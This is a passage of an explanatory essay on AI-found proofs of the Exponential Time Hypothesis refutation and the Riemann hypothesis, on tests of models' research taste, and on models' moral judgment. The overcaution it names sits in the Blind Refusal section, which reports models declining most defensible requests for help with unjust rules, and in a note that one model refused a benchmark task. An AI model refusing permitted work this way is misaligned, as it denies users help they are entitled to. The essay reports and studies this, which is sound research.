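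*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes OpenAI's algorithm. Leaving aside a smaller factor, its running time is

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

The exponent divided by n is roughly log log n / √log n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. With base-2 logarithms and constants ignored, the ratio is 0.66 when n is 2^100 and 0.13 when n is 2^10,000. It eventually falls below any fixed c, which the hypothesis ruled out.

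Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Szeider also checked the Lean theorem and found that it correctly states the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Fortnow points out that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

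Anthropic gives an unusually clear account of who did what in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). A Claude research model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, using 14 million output tokens. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. People had already supplied the question, the definitions and a large literature. The paper's 92 references range from satisfiability to tensors and the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. They don't show which ideas the model needed, but they suggest it could draw on fields that few 3-SAT specialists would know well.

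Anthropic describes OpenAI's result as independent and concurrent. If so, the discovery was probably not one lucky sample, since two separately trained systems with access to much the same human literature reached the same conclusion at about the same time, as human researchers sometimes do. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook (2026) reported another simplification a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

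### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A good estimate of the number of primes up to n comes from treating each whole number x as if it had a 1/ln x chance of being prime. There are 78,498 primes up to n = 1,000,000, and the estimate is about 130 too high. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than √n, which is 1,000 here.

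On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. People contributed much more to this search than to the 3-SAT algorithm. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One of their methods, due to Stepanov, constructs a polynomial that is zero at each of the N points to be counted, with each zero repeated m times. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so

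N ≤ D / m

More repetition gives a tighter limit. Finding an equivalent of m for whole numbers is difficult because repeated zeros are closely tied to derivatives, and nobody can differentiate a whole number in the ordinary sense.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of Alpöge's account. Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas from a simplified setting, one of them itself new, and guided the work to a comparable situation for the real problem. The approach replaced repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, which are known operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed using √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X, or 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge describes this as one of tens of such contributions and writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

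People supplied the question, Stepanov's method, theta lifts and the general direction, while Claude supplied many of the decisive later steps. The work also drew on a different AI's result, from OpenAI's release, that used Stepanov's approach. Alpöge's timeline starts with that result on October 6 and ends on November 16. This account relies on one participant's memory and a timeline that Claude helped compile. Nobody has repeated the search without Alpöge, so the proof doesn't establish that Claude could have found the route alone.

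The proof is much more certain than the division of credit. No person could check its 17 million lines of Lean by reading them. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof a day after its release. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory is sound, which addresses the kind of flaw that worried Aaronson.

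Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran further checks and found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Explaining the proof to people is taking longer. Rubinstein's draft guide, written with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by November 22, but it still reduced the argument to 13 hypotheses without fully proving any of them. A shortened version of the Lean proof followed on November 25.

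### What a perfect imitator would have written

Pure repetition of human text could not have produced the Riemann proof, as the formula for imitation shows. People had written failed attempts, partial results and explanations of why the Riemann hypothesis was hard to prove, and a perfect imitator would write more of the same. Aaronson was being ironic when he called the models behind the proof "stochastic parrots", a term critics have long used to say that language models repeat patterns from human text without understanding.

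Pooling those answers, as the chess models pooled moves, would not have helped either, because none of the answers was a proof. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo was working on a separate 940-page manuscript, but Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself said it was far from ready.

A model could still have borrowed the conclusion that the Riemann hypothesis is true, since most mathematicians thought so. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, borrowing would have led it to the wrong answer, because a large literature assumed the hypothesis. In another of OpenAI's October results, the model proved that a quantum computer can efficiently carry out any operation on its quantum bits if it can consult a suitable table of yes-or-no answers. Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had asked in 2007 whether this was possible, and Aaronson describes the result as the opposite of what most experts expected,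 so the model can't have copied its conclusion from them.

The proofs may still consist largely of human ideas in new combinations. A model that has read most of mathematics can combine techniques that no single person knows all of. The small models did something similar with facts from different experts, but over far shorter chains of reasoning. The new code in the Unique Games proof suggests that models can also invent objects, although inventing is hard to distinguish from combining when every formal proof uses the same few rules. It also isn't clear how much of these systems' skill came from training against checkers and how much from larger base models. We can't tell from the experiments on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

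The models still inherited a great deal from people, who had written the axioms, the definitions, Lean itself and the library of earlier theorems, and had decided that these problems were worth solving. A proof checker also tests only the proof, so it could not settle in advance whether an attempt to find one would succeed. Just before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus were still predicting a solution to the Riemann hypothesis around 2035. When someone asked Claude how likely such an effort was to succeed within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. One answer is weak evidence, but Claude's forecast was at least as far off as those of the people it had learned from.

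## Judging which research is worth doing

A proof assistant can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that the theorem was worth proving. People had chosen the famous problems that AI solved in late 2026. Claude's 0.05% forecast would have been a poor reason to skip the Riemann hypothesis. Researchers call the ability to pick promising problems and experiments "research taste". They can test a model's taste by measuring how often it agrees with experts, or by carrying out the research it recommends and measuring the results.

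### Ninety-two pairs of proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. AI safety research is work on preventing harm from advanced AI.

The team started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have prompted them, and the team added some of its own. Claude then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 of the questions. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner.

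Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which one researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that researchers from outside the original discussion would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time.

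The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the test can't reliably rank the models.

Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs overall. It agreed on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, which implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. The researchers and the models had a scoring guide with instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often judged by that anyway. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17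 points. Some of the disagreement therefore came from models applying the wrong standard rather than from an inability to judge research.

A critic objected that neither side had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. The models wrote at most a few thousand tokens for each judgment. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, but the other models did not improve consistently, so more time alone might not have closed the gap. Each model also worked alone but was compared with researchers who had discussed the proposals, and the researchers did better than chance only after those discussions.

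### How often good judges agree

Low agreement between experts doesn't necessarily mean that they have no skill. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each of two judges independently picks it with probability a. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

chance of agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

| Each judge picks the better proposal | Two judges agree |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
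| 62% | 53% |
| 73% | 61% |
| 87% | 77% |

Researchers who agree only 53% of the time could each be right 62% of the time. Errors in the labels also limit how well a model can score. If the researchers behind the final labels were right 87% of the time, a model with perfect judgment would agree with them 87% of the time and be marked wrong on the other 13%.

The formula assumes independent errors, but experts in one field read the same papers and may share the same mistaken beliefs. If most of them wrongly expect a technique to fail, a model will lose marks for correctly predicting that it will work and gain marks for repeating the common belief, so the score will measure borrowed judgment more than good judgment.

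Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and classified the reasons for disagreement. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a second reading can fix. In 23%, the researchers disagreed about what would happen, such as whether a technique would carry over to new situations, and running the experiment could settle many of these disagreements. In 21%, they weighted importance, novelty and the chance of success differently, which an experiment cannot settle.

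Agreement also varies widely between tests. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas from six AI systems on qualities such as importance and novelty. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' scores about as well (0.59) as the experts' scores correlated with one another (0.57 on average). Weaker models agreed with the experts less. The ideas came from systems of different designs, so they may have varied more in quality than Claude's safety proposals, which would make them easier to rank.

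A model can also match experts' scores without being able to tell good ideas from bad. If experts give most proposals about 6 out of 10, a judge that gives every proposal a 6 will rarely be far off. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found a similar pattern in GPT-4.1, whose scores on criteria such as soundness were fairly near the human average but only weakly related to which proposals people rated higher.

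### Training a model on scientists' ratings

If taste consists of expert judgments, developers could collect those judgments and train a model on them. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with a survey in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They took the research puzzle from each of 121,640 preprints (papers that scientists post online before journals review them), mostly in biology and medicine, and had 26 language models propose hypotheses that might solve the puzzles. They then asked the preprints' authors to rate five of these hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and to say how willing they would be to pursue them. 6,749 scientists took part.

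The models that Bao and colleagues tested as judges, all from 2025, were poor at predicting scientists' ratings of hypotheses. They gave nearly every hypothesis a fairly high score, while the scientists rated weak ones harshly. No model's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any quality.

The team then trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model with 14 billion parameters, on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. On new pairs in biology, the model picked the hypothesis the scientist had rated higher 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The best of three leading general-purpose reward models scored between 49% and 55% on the same qualities across all the fields. So a small model can learn a good deal of scientific taste directly from scientists' ratings, even though much larger models had not learned it from reading.

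Bao and colleagues point out that these scores exceed the 61% agreement between independent reviewers of conference papers, but that doesn't mean the model judges science better than the reviewers do. By the formula above, reviewers who agree 61% of the time could each be right 73% of the time, and a model that had learned only their shared standard could agree with each of them 73% of the time. Training on thousands of ratings averages out individual lapses, as it did for the chess models. The reviewers were also judging complete papers, not short hypotheses, so their agreement rate is only roughly comparable to the model's scores.

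The ratings may not be a good guide to what is worth pursuing. Scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work, and a hypothesis's probability of being true influenced them more than its novelty did. All the scientists knew that the hypotheses came from AI, and senior scientists were less willing to pursue them even when they rated them as highly as others did. The small model learned from the ratings of novelty, feasibility and probability, so it did not copy this reluctance directly. But the scientists also rated familiar ideas as more probable. They may be right, since familiar ideas often have more evidence behind them, but the ratings alone can't show whether they are.

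Scientists rarely propose that an expected effect does not exist, and models also seem to exaggerate this habit. Such hypotheses appeared in only 0.8% of these papers, and every model proposed them even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where a paper had proposed one, none of the models did. Journals tend to publish positive findings, so the training text contains few negative ones, and a model that leans towards common answers will almost never give a rare kind. The training text also includes hardly any failed experiments or rejected grant applications, from which scientists learn what not to try.

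Models can also learn taste from citations. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) used reinforcement learning on signals from the research community to train models to judge and propose ideas with high potential impact. Citations come after the research, so they carry some information about how it turned out. But each citation also reflects another scientist's choice about what to read and build on, and a fashionable mistake can be cited many times. Bao and colleagues expect any model of current taste to need updating, because scientists keep revising their standards for judging ideas.

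### Taste as computing time saved

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and people open-ended problems in AI development, such as choosing pretraining data or predicting human preferences. They scored the finished product, so the scores didn't depend on whether anyone approved of the experiments. They created all eight tasks from scratch and kept them secret so that solutions would not be in the models' training data.

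The person or model under test only designed experiments and interpreted the results. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote all the code and ran the experiments, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. Twenty-four experts took part, at least two per task, all of whom had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The best expert attempt at each task became the human standard.

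Taste is then the computing time that good choices save:

multiplier = expert's chip hours ÷ model's chip hours, to reach the same score

The comparison uses the final score of whichever attempt did worse. If the expert finishes after 40 hours with a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model finishes after 40 hours with a score that the expert reached in 10, it is 0.25.

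The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. So it probably has better taste than the experts on tasks of this kind, but how much better is very uncertain, because results often varied enormously between tasks. It refused one of the eight tasks, which made almost no difference to its score. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' multipliers had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

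A test of agreement with experts might have missed this, because here a model gets credit for a good experiment even if every expert would have advised against it. Claude's search for better weak-to-strong training methods had the same advantage, because every attempt was ranked by score. But both cases depend on having a score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts had not attempted the harder version.

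The models' ideas still came mostly from other people. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the submissions by how new their methods were. Some followed a known recipe, others combined published techniques, and a few changed a technique in an important way, but none contained a component absent from the literature. The same was true of the experts' submissions, 72% of which combined published techniques. Combining known methods well was evidently enough to do well on these tasks, so the results don't show whether a model can recognize the value of a wholly new idea.

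The experts were still better at deciding whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Because everyone was given a problem, the test measures how well people and models choose experiments, but not how well they choose problems.

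### Better studies of less interesting questions

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, separated these two skills in political science. For their test, SnyderBench, they asked 19 models to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model first saw summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading scholar in the field and formerly Hall's adviser. AI graders and doctoral students who did not know Snyder's work well then compared the models' proposals with condensed versions of his highly cited papers, without knowing which was which.

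The judges chose which study would answer its own question more convincingly and which would teach us more about something important. GPT-4 beat Snyder on study design only 9% of the time, but nearly all the leading models released in 2026 won more often than they lost. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, although those states may differ in many other ways. The newer models looked for natural experiments, in which a chance event, such as a very close election, separates otherwise similar groups. The models still mostly lost on the importance of the question.

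The human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that the quality of a political question may not be a meaningful target for AI, or that people may value a question partly because a person asked it. Blind grading makes the second explanation less likely, unless graders could recognize the AI's writing. The first explanation fits the overall result poorly, because if graders had no common standard, Snyder's questions should have won about half the time, but they did considerably better.

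The earlier formula shows how both findings can be true. If, hypothetically, each grader preferred Snyder's question 65% of the time, two graders would agree on only about 55% of pairs. Each verdict would look almost random, even though Snyder would clearly win overall. The graders may therefore share a weak standard, but that standard could be a preference for the kind of question political scientists already study.

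Research design is easier to judge because it has rules. A reader can work out whether a comparison leaves another explanation open, and textbooks cover how to avoid the common mistakes. That could be why the models improved so much faster at design than at choosing questions.

### Proposals and the papers that followed

Experts also show their taste in the research they choose to do. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals written by AI agents with papers that people published between January and August 2026 in the same four areas of AI research. The agents could search only papers published by the end of 2025.

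Each idea was divided into five parts, including the problem, the approach and the research plan, with more weight given to parts that papers rarely share. By this measure, the human papers covered only 11% to 14% of one another's ideas. The agents' proposals covered roughly 2% on average, or 18% of the human level. The agents often found the same problems as the researchers, but seldom the same approaches. Producing up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap.

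The comparison has several weaknesses as evidence that the models have poor taste. Researchers writing in mid-2026 had read new papers that the agents could not see, so their ideas were more likely to resemble one another's. Several of the models were small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Llama 4 Scout, from April 2025, usually matched more of the human ideas than Flash-Lite did, which came out 15 months later. If matching were a good measure of taste, we would expect the newer model to do better.

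The published papers were also what remained after researchers had dropped ideas that failed and revised the rest, while the agents submitted untested plans. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) has the same problem, because it also compares models' ideas with published papers. A fairer test would give people the same reading as the models and ask for their first, untested ideas.

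Zhong and colleagues tested whether the unusual proposals were overlooked opportunities. Experts who did not know which ideas came from AI expected the proposals to succeed less often than the human papers, and gave the lowest ratings to proposals that matched no paper. This is decent evidence that most of the unusual proposals were weak. But the ratings again measure agreement with experts, who were only predicting success and may underrate an idea for the same reason that nobody in the field has pursued it.

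### What only results can settle

When a model disagrees with an expert about a proposal, the model may be wrong or may have noticed something the expert missed, but its agreement score falls equally in both cases. Before October 2026, many specialists would probably have thought a plan to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis was unlikely to succeed, and they would have been wrong. Most unpopular ideas probably still fail, and the models had also attempted thousands of problems that they did not solve.

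To test whether experts choose better than models, researchers could take pairs of proposals on which the two disagree, carry out both, and count how often the experts' choice does better. If the true figure were 60%, they would need about 200 pairs to have a good chance of telling it from 50%. Projects in the Anthropic fellowship can last four months and use $15,000 of computing a month, so the 400 projects could cost $24 million in computing alone if they were that size. AI agents might make this much cheaper for short experiments like those in TasteVal, which produce results within hours.

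Ordinary records can't easily replace such an experiment, because they mostly contain results from research that somebody chose to fund. If experts reject a good idea and nobody tries it, the records won't show their error, and a model trained on those records will learn to reject similar ideas. Some results also take a long time to arrive. A safety study about how future AI systems will behave may be impossible to score until those systems exist.

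In political science, results would tell us less about which research was worth doing. If one study establishes how newspapers affect elections and another establishes how courts do, someone still has to decide which finding was more worth knowing.

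## Moral verdicts learned from human verdicts

Experiments can partly test judgments about research proposals, by eventually showing that a rejected project would have worked, but no measurement will show that a lie was wrong. Researchers therefore train and test models on people's moral verdicts, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has good judgment or has only borrowed people's.

### Delphi's 1.7 million judgments

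The best-known early attempt was Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021) built it by training an 11-billion-parameter language model on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of everyday situations. A user typed in a situation and Delphi returned a short verdict. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

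Delphi gave the same verdict as people 92.8% of the time on situations held out from the collection, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, which had no special training in morals. The score measures agreement with the crowd, so a model would not score lower for having learned the crowd's prejudices.

The public sent Delphi over four million queries, and users soon posted racist and sexist answers it had given. The developers released updates to prevent such answers and made it clearer that the website was only a research demonstration.

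Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave Delphi standard psychological questionnaires, with each item worded in several ways. Delphi rejected the statement that an action can never be wrong if it conforms to society's traditions. It also rejected the statement that such an action may be wrong, although one of the two must be true. It rejected every statement that harming someone can be justified for the greater good, yet it accepted diverting a runaway streetcar so that it would kill one worker instead of five. People contradict themselves too, but Fraser and colleagues argue that a program works like a policy, so we should expect it to be more consistent.

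Delphi also often failed to distinguish odd behaviour from wrong behaviour. It classified 11 of 16 harmless breaches of convention as wrong, including putting ketchup on a chicken Caesar salad. People had rated such behaviour 0.2 on average on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4.

Delphi's answers generally resembled the views of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, who had probably supplied most of the judgments. For example, the answers gave more weight to care and fairness than to loyalty and authority. Its answer on abortion changed from "It's murder" in an early version to "It's acceptable" in a later one, and many Americans would disagree with either answer.

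### Can an average opinion be right?

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, objected to the whole approach. At best, they argue, such a model gives the answers a poll of the people in its data would give. They contrast this with a contest Francis Galton described in 1907, in which people guessed an ox's weight and the average guess was very close. The guessers' independent errors largely cancelled out, as errors do when a chess model plays the most common move. But nobody can measure how wrong an action is, so Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat moral verdicts like guesses of an ox's weight.

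Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have true answers. Even if they do, averaging people's verdicts would be an unreliable way to find them, because it doesn't remove a prejudice they share, just as it doesn't correct the doctor's consistent misreading of a rare illness. Talat and colleagues mention that prejudice against Roma people is common in much of Europe, and that American institutions once justified slavery.

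In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues answer that Delphi describes moral opinion and that a complete system would need more than that. They draw on the political philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for patterns in many people's moral judgments. In 1971 he added principles of justice, with either the principle or the popular judgment giving way when the two conflict. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a first step towards the part of this method that starts from people's judgments. They add that AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences, such as screening job applicants, so not teaching models about morality has risks too.

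This is a fair answer to the charge that they mistook a poll for moral truth. But Delphi's training lacked the part of Rawls's method that would deal with prejudice, a step for rejecting beliefs that most of its annotators shared. Talat and colleagues also point out that a verdict like "It's wrong" is guidance on how to act, whatever Delphi's developers meant it to describe.

### The rightfully convicted prisoners

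General-purpose models later matched people's moral ratings without Delphi's special training. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings. Some researchers took this as a sign that models could replace human participants in psychology experiments.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the match held after small edits. The researchers changed a few words, or sometimes a single letter, in 30 of the scenarios to give each a different meaning. For example, a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became a campaign to release rightfully convicted ones. They had 374 people in the United States rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and had four models rate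 both sets.

People's average rating of the prisoner campaign fell from 2.60 to −1.35. GPT-4o mini's rating hardly moved, from 3.86 to 3.81. The results for all 30 pairs were similar:

| Rater | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, reworded scenarios | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
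| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

GPT-4o mini's ratings of the reworded scenarios correlated at 0.98 with people's ratings of the original ones. In effect, it was still giving the human verdict on the original wording. The originals came from published psychology studies, so the models may well have seen them, or something very similar, in training. This is among the clearest evidence of borrowed judgment from tests on altered tasks, and unlike most such tests outside morals, it includes a comparison with people.

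Training on more human data did not solve the problem. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 that its developers fine-tuned to predict human behaviour, using about 10 million responses from 160 psychology experiments. It did no better than Llama on the reworded scenarios.

The models might have treated the new words as typing errors, although the instructions given to both models and people said that strange wording was not a mistake. Some edits produced absurd situations, such as closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito. Others barely changed the case morally. For example, people rated driving a second out of one's way for a friend almost the same as driving an hour.

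Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalize by how similar the text is, not by what it means. That fits GPT-4o mini well, though even it responded to some edits. Its rating of setting traps rose from −3.96 to −1.59 when the victims changed from stray cats to rats, while people's rose from −2.78 to 1.24. Llama's ratings moved about half as much as people's on average, so they evidently reflected some of the new meaning.

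These results are a poor guide to how the leading models of late 2026 would rate the same pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2023, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 from mid-2024. None of the four models was trained to reason at length before answering, and such training helped o1-preview considerably on rare versions of other tasks.

### Grading the reasoning

Knowing that a model agrees with a human verdict tells us little about how the model reached it. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar proposes testing how models handle reasons instead. For Lazar, moral competence is the ability to recognize, understand and act on moral reasons. Not every dilemma needs one correct answer on this view, but a good response has to be well reasoned and fall within the range of views that a society with many moral outlooks can accept.

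Lazar distinguishes analytical competence, which is knowing what the reasons support, from practical competence, which is acting accordingly. Competence can also be local, meaning that a model reasons well about a single case, or global, meaning that its judgments fit together across many cases. Lazar thinks current models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person, and that local competence on written cases is either already achieved or within reach.

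MoReBench, a test that Chiu and colleagues published in 2025, seemed to contradict this. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, and an AI judge scores a model's analysis of each one against a philosopher's rubric. The best models scored about 60–70%, according to Lazar.

That score is hard to judge because the philosophers wrote rubrics, not analyses, so there is no human score to compare it with. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) therefore had models write rubrics too. On 100 of the dilemmas, they measured how much of the philosopher's rubric each model covered in its own rubric and in an ordinary analysis.

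| Model | Coverage in its analysis | Coverage in its own rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The models evidently know many relevant considerations that they leave out of a single analysis. But a good analysis has to select and weigh considerations, not just list everything that might matter, as a rubric can. A model with only three billion parameters covered 81%, so the task may mostly test recall of considerations that people often write about. Zhu and Lazar suggest that models acquire this knowledge in pretraining, and that later training affects how well they organize it. We would also need to know how much of one philosopher's rubric another would cover before calling 89% human-level performance.

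The models' rubrics also included considerations that the philosophers missed. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the philosophers, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 items found only in a model's rubric and 2,542 found only in a philosopher's. Almost half of the models' extra items concerned practical wisdom or the framing of the answer, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The models and philosophers had about the same number of extra items on consequences, harms and benefits (878 and 917, respectively).

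Zhu and Lazar also blame the wording of the philosophers' rubrics for part of the models' low scores. The instructions for MoReBench were to write items that most good answers would satisfy, whatever their line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 items in the public half of the test, and 44% were rewritten by GPT-5.4 and a second model. Many of those had been too specific or had combined several demands, such as being both "suitable and humane". After the rewrite, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

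A more general item is easier to satisfy, so some increase was inevitable. AI models also decided which human standards were too narrow. In a better-controlled comparison, Zhu and Lazar took 5,181 pairs of items in which a philosopher and a model had made much the same point, and applied both versions to the same answers. The answers satisfied the philosophers' version 81.4% of the time and the models' version 89.4% of the time. The philosophers' wording does seem to lower scores, but by less than the rewriting experiment suggests.

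Neither version of MoReBench measures much of what a stronger model adds. The four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored within one percentage point of GPT-5.4 both before and after the rewriting. Zhu and Lazar accept that a rubric can't properly test whether the recommended action follows from the argument. Lazar adds that whoever condenses a real situation into fewer than 500 words has already noticed most of what matters.

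### Help with breaking bad rules

A model that analyses a dilemma well may still handle a real request badly. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, generated 1,290 requests for help getting around a rule. In most of them, the rule was unjust or absurd, came from someone with no right to impose it, was applied unfairly, or allowed for a justified exception. For example, a user might want to evade a housing policy that discriminates against families or a workplace rule that the employer changed retroactively. The rest were control cases, in which the rule was fair and a model should decline.

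The researchers tested 18 model versions from seven families, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4. The models declined 75.4% of the requests in which breaking the rule was defensible. This figure includes answers that offered sympathy or general information but did not help with the request. The models helped with 24.6% of these requests and 4.2% of the control cases, so they distinguished somewhat between the two.

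Some refusals may have been better justified, because an automated check found that 57.4% of the defensible requests called for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, such as knowledge about cybersecurity. The models still declined 59.6% of the remaining requests, which is the fairer measure of the problem.

Making models more willing to help would not be enough. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of the defensible requests, but it also helped with 33.5% of the control cases. The GPT-5.4 models helped with at most 10.8% of the defensible requests, and letting the main model reason first made little difference. Claude and Gemini were best at telling good rules from bad ones, though they also declined many requests they should have helped with.

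More than half of the refusals discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed. Human checkers found that the AI judge reported such discussion too readily, so the true share is probably lower. Pattison and colleagues conclude that models can often reason about a bad rule without that reasoning affecting their response. In Lazar's terms, their practical competence is weaker than their analytical competence.

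But declining can be reasonable. The researchers wrote each request so that its facts would settle whether the rule deserved compliance, but in a real dispute a model gets only the user's side, and the user may be lying. A developer might reasonably prefer a model that is cautious about breaking rules, although refusing nearly 60% of harmless requests seems hard to defend on those grounds.

Lazar attributes the refusals to post-training, the fine-tuning that follows pretraining, and suspects that OpenAI's models learn to defer to authority from the company's written specification for them. The large differences between companies fit this explanation, because their models presumably learned from much of the same human text. That text includes many forum posts in which people help each other get around bad rules. If Lazar is right, the models defer because the judgment of a small group of developers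 and raters overrides what the wider public wrote. We can't confirm this from the study, which did not compare the same models before and after post-training.

### Preferences that reverse on a ladder

Global competence is harder to test because it involves many judgments at once. For example, a model that prefers a modest improvement in public health to a new museum should also prefer a large improvement to the museum. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences follow this pattern.

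They built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement arranged from least to most desirable. Models then chose between each version and 30 other statements, with 20 trials for every pair. If p₁ to p₇ are the shares of trials that the seven versions win against one of those statements, coherent preferences require

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

The whole sequence fails if any version wins a smaller share of its trials than the one before it, for example if the fourth wins 50% and the fifth wins 48%.

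Claude Opus 4.6 passed 80.1% of the time when it reasoned before answering, the best result of any model. GPT-5.4 passed 58.6% of the time with reasoning and 41.3% without. When the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time, but their preferences became inconsistent when they compared those versions with something else.

Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that more capable models have more coherent values. Ajayi and colleagues did not find this trend. GPT-5.4 mini had more coherent values than the full GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning.

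A high score doesn't always mean a model has coherent values, though. A model that prefers all seven versions to the museum every time will pass, because its win rate never falls. Opus 4.6's average win rates changed little from one version to the next, which may have helped it score well.

Coherence also varied by subject. Without reasoning, models passed an average of 68% of the time on statements about life and species, but only 40% on religion and 38% on personal freedom. Reasoning raised the average for life and species to 89% and barely changed the other two.

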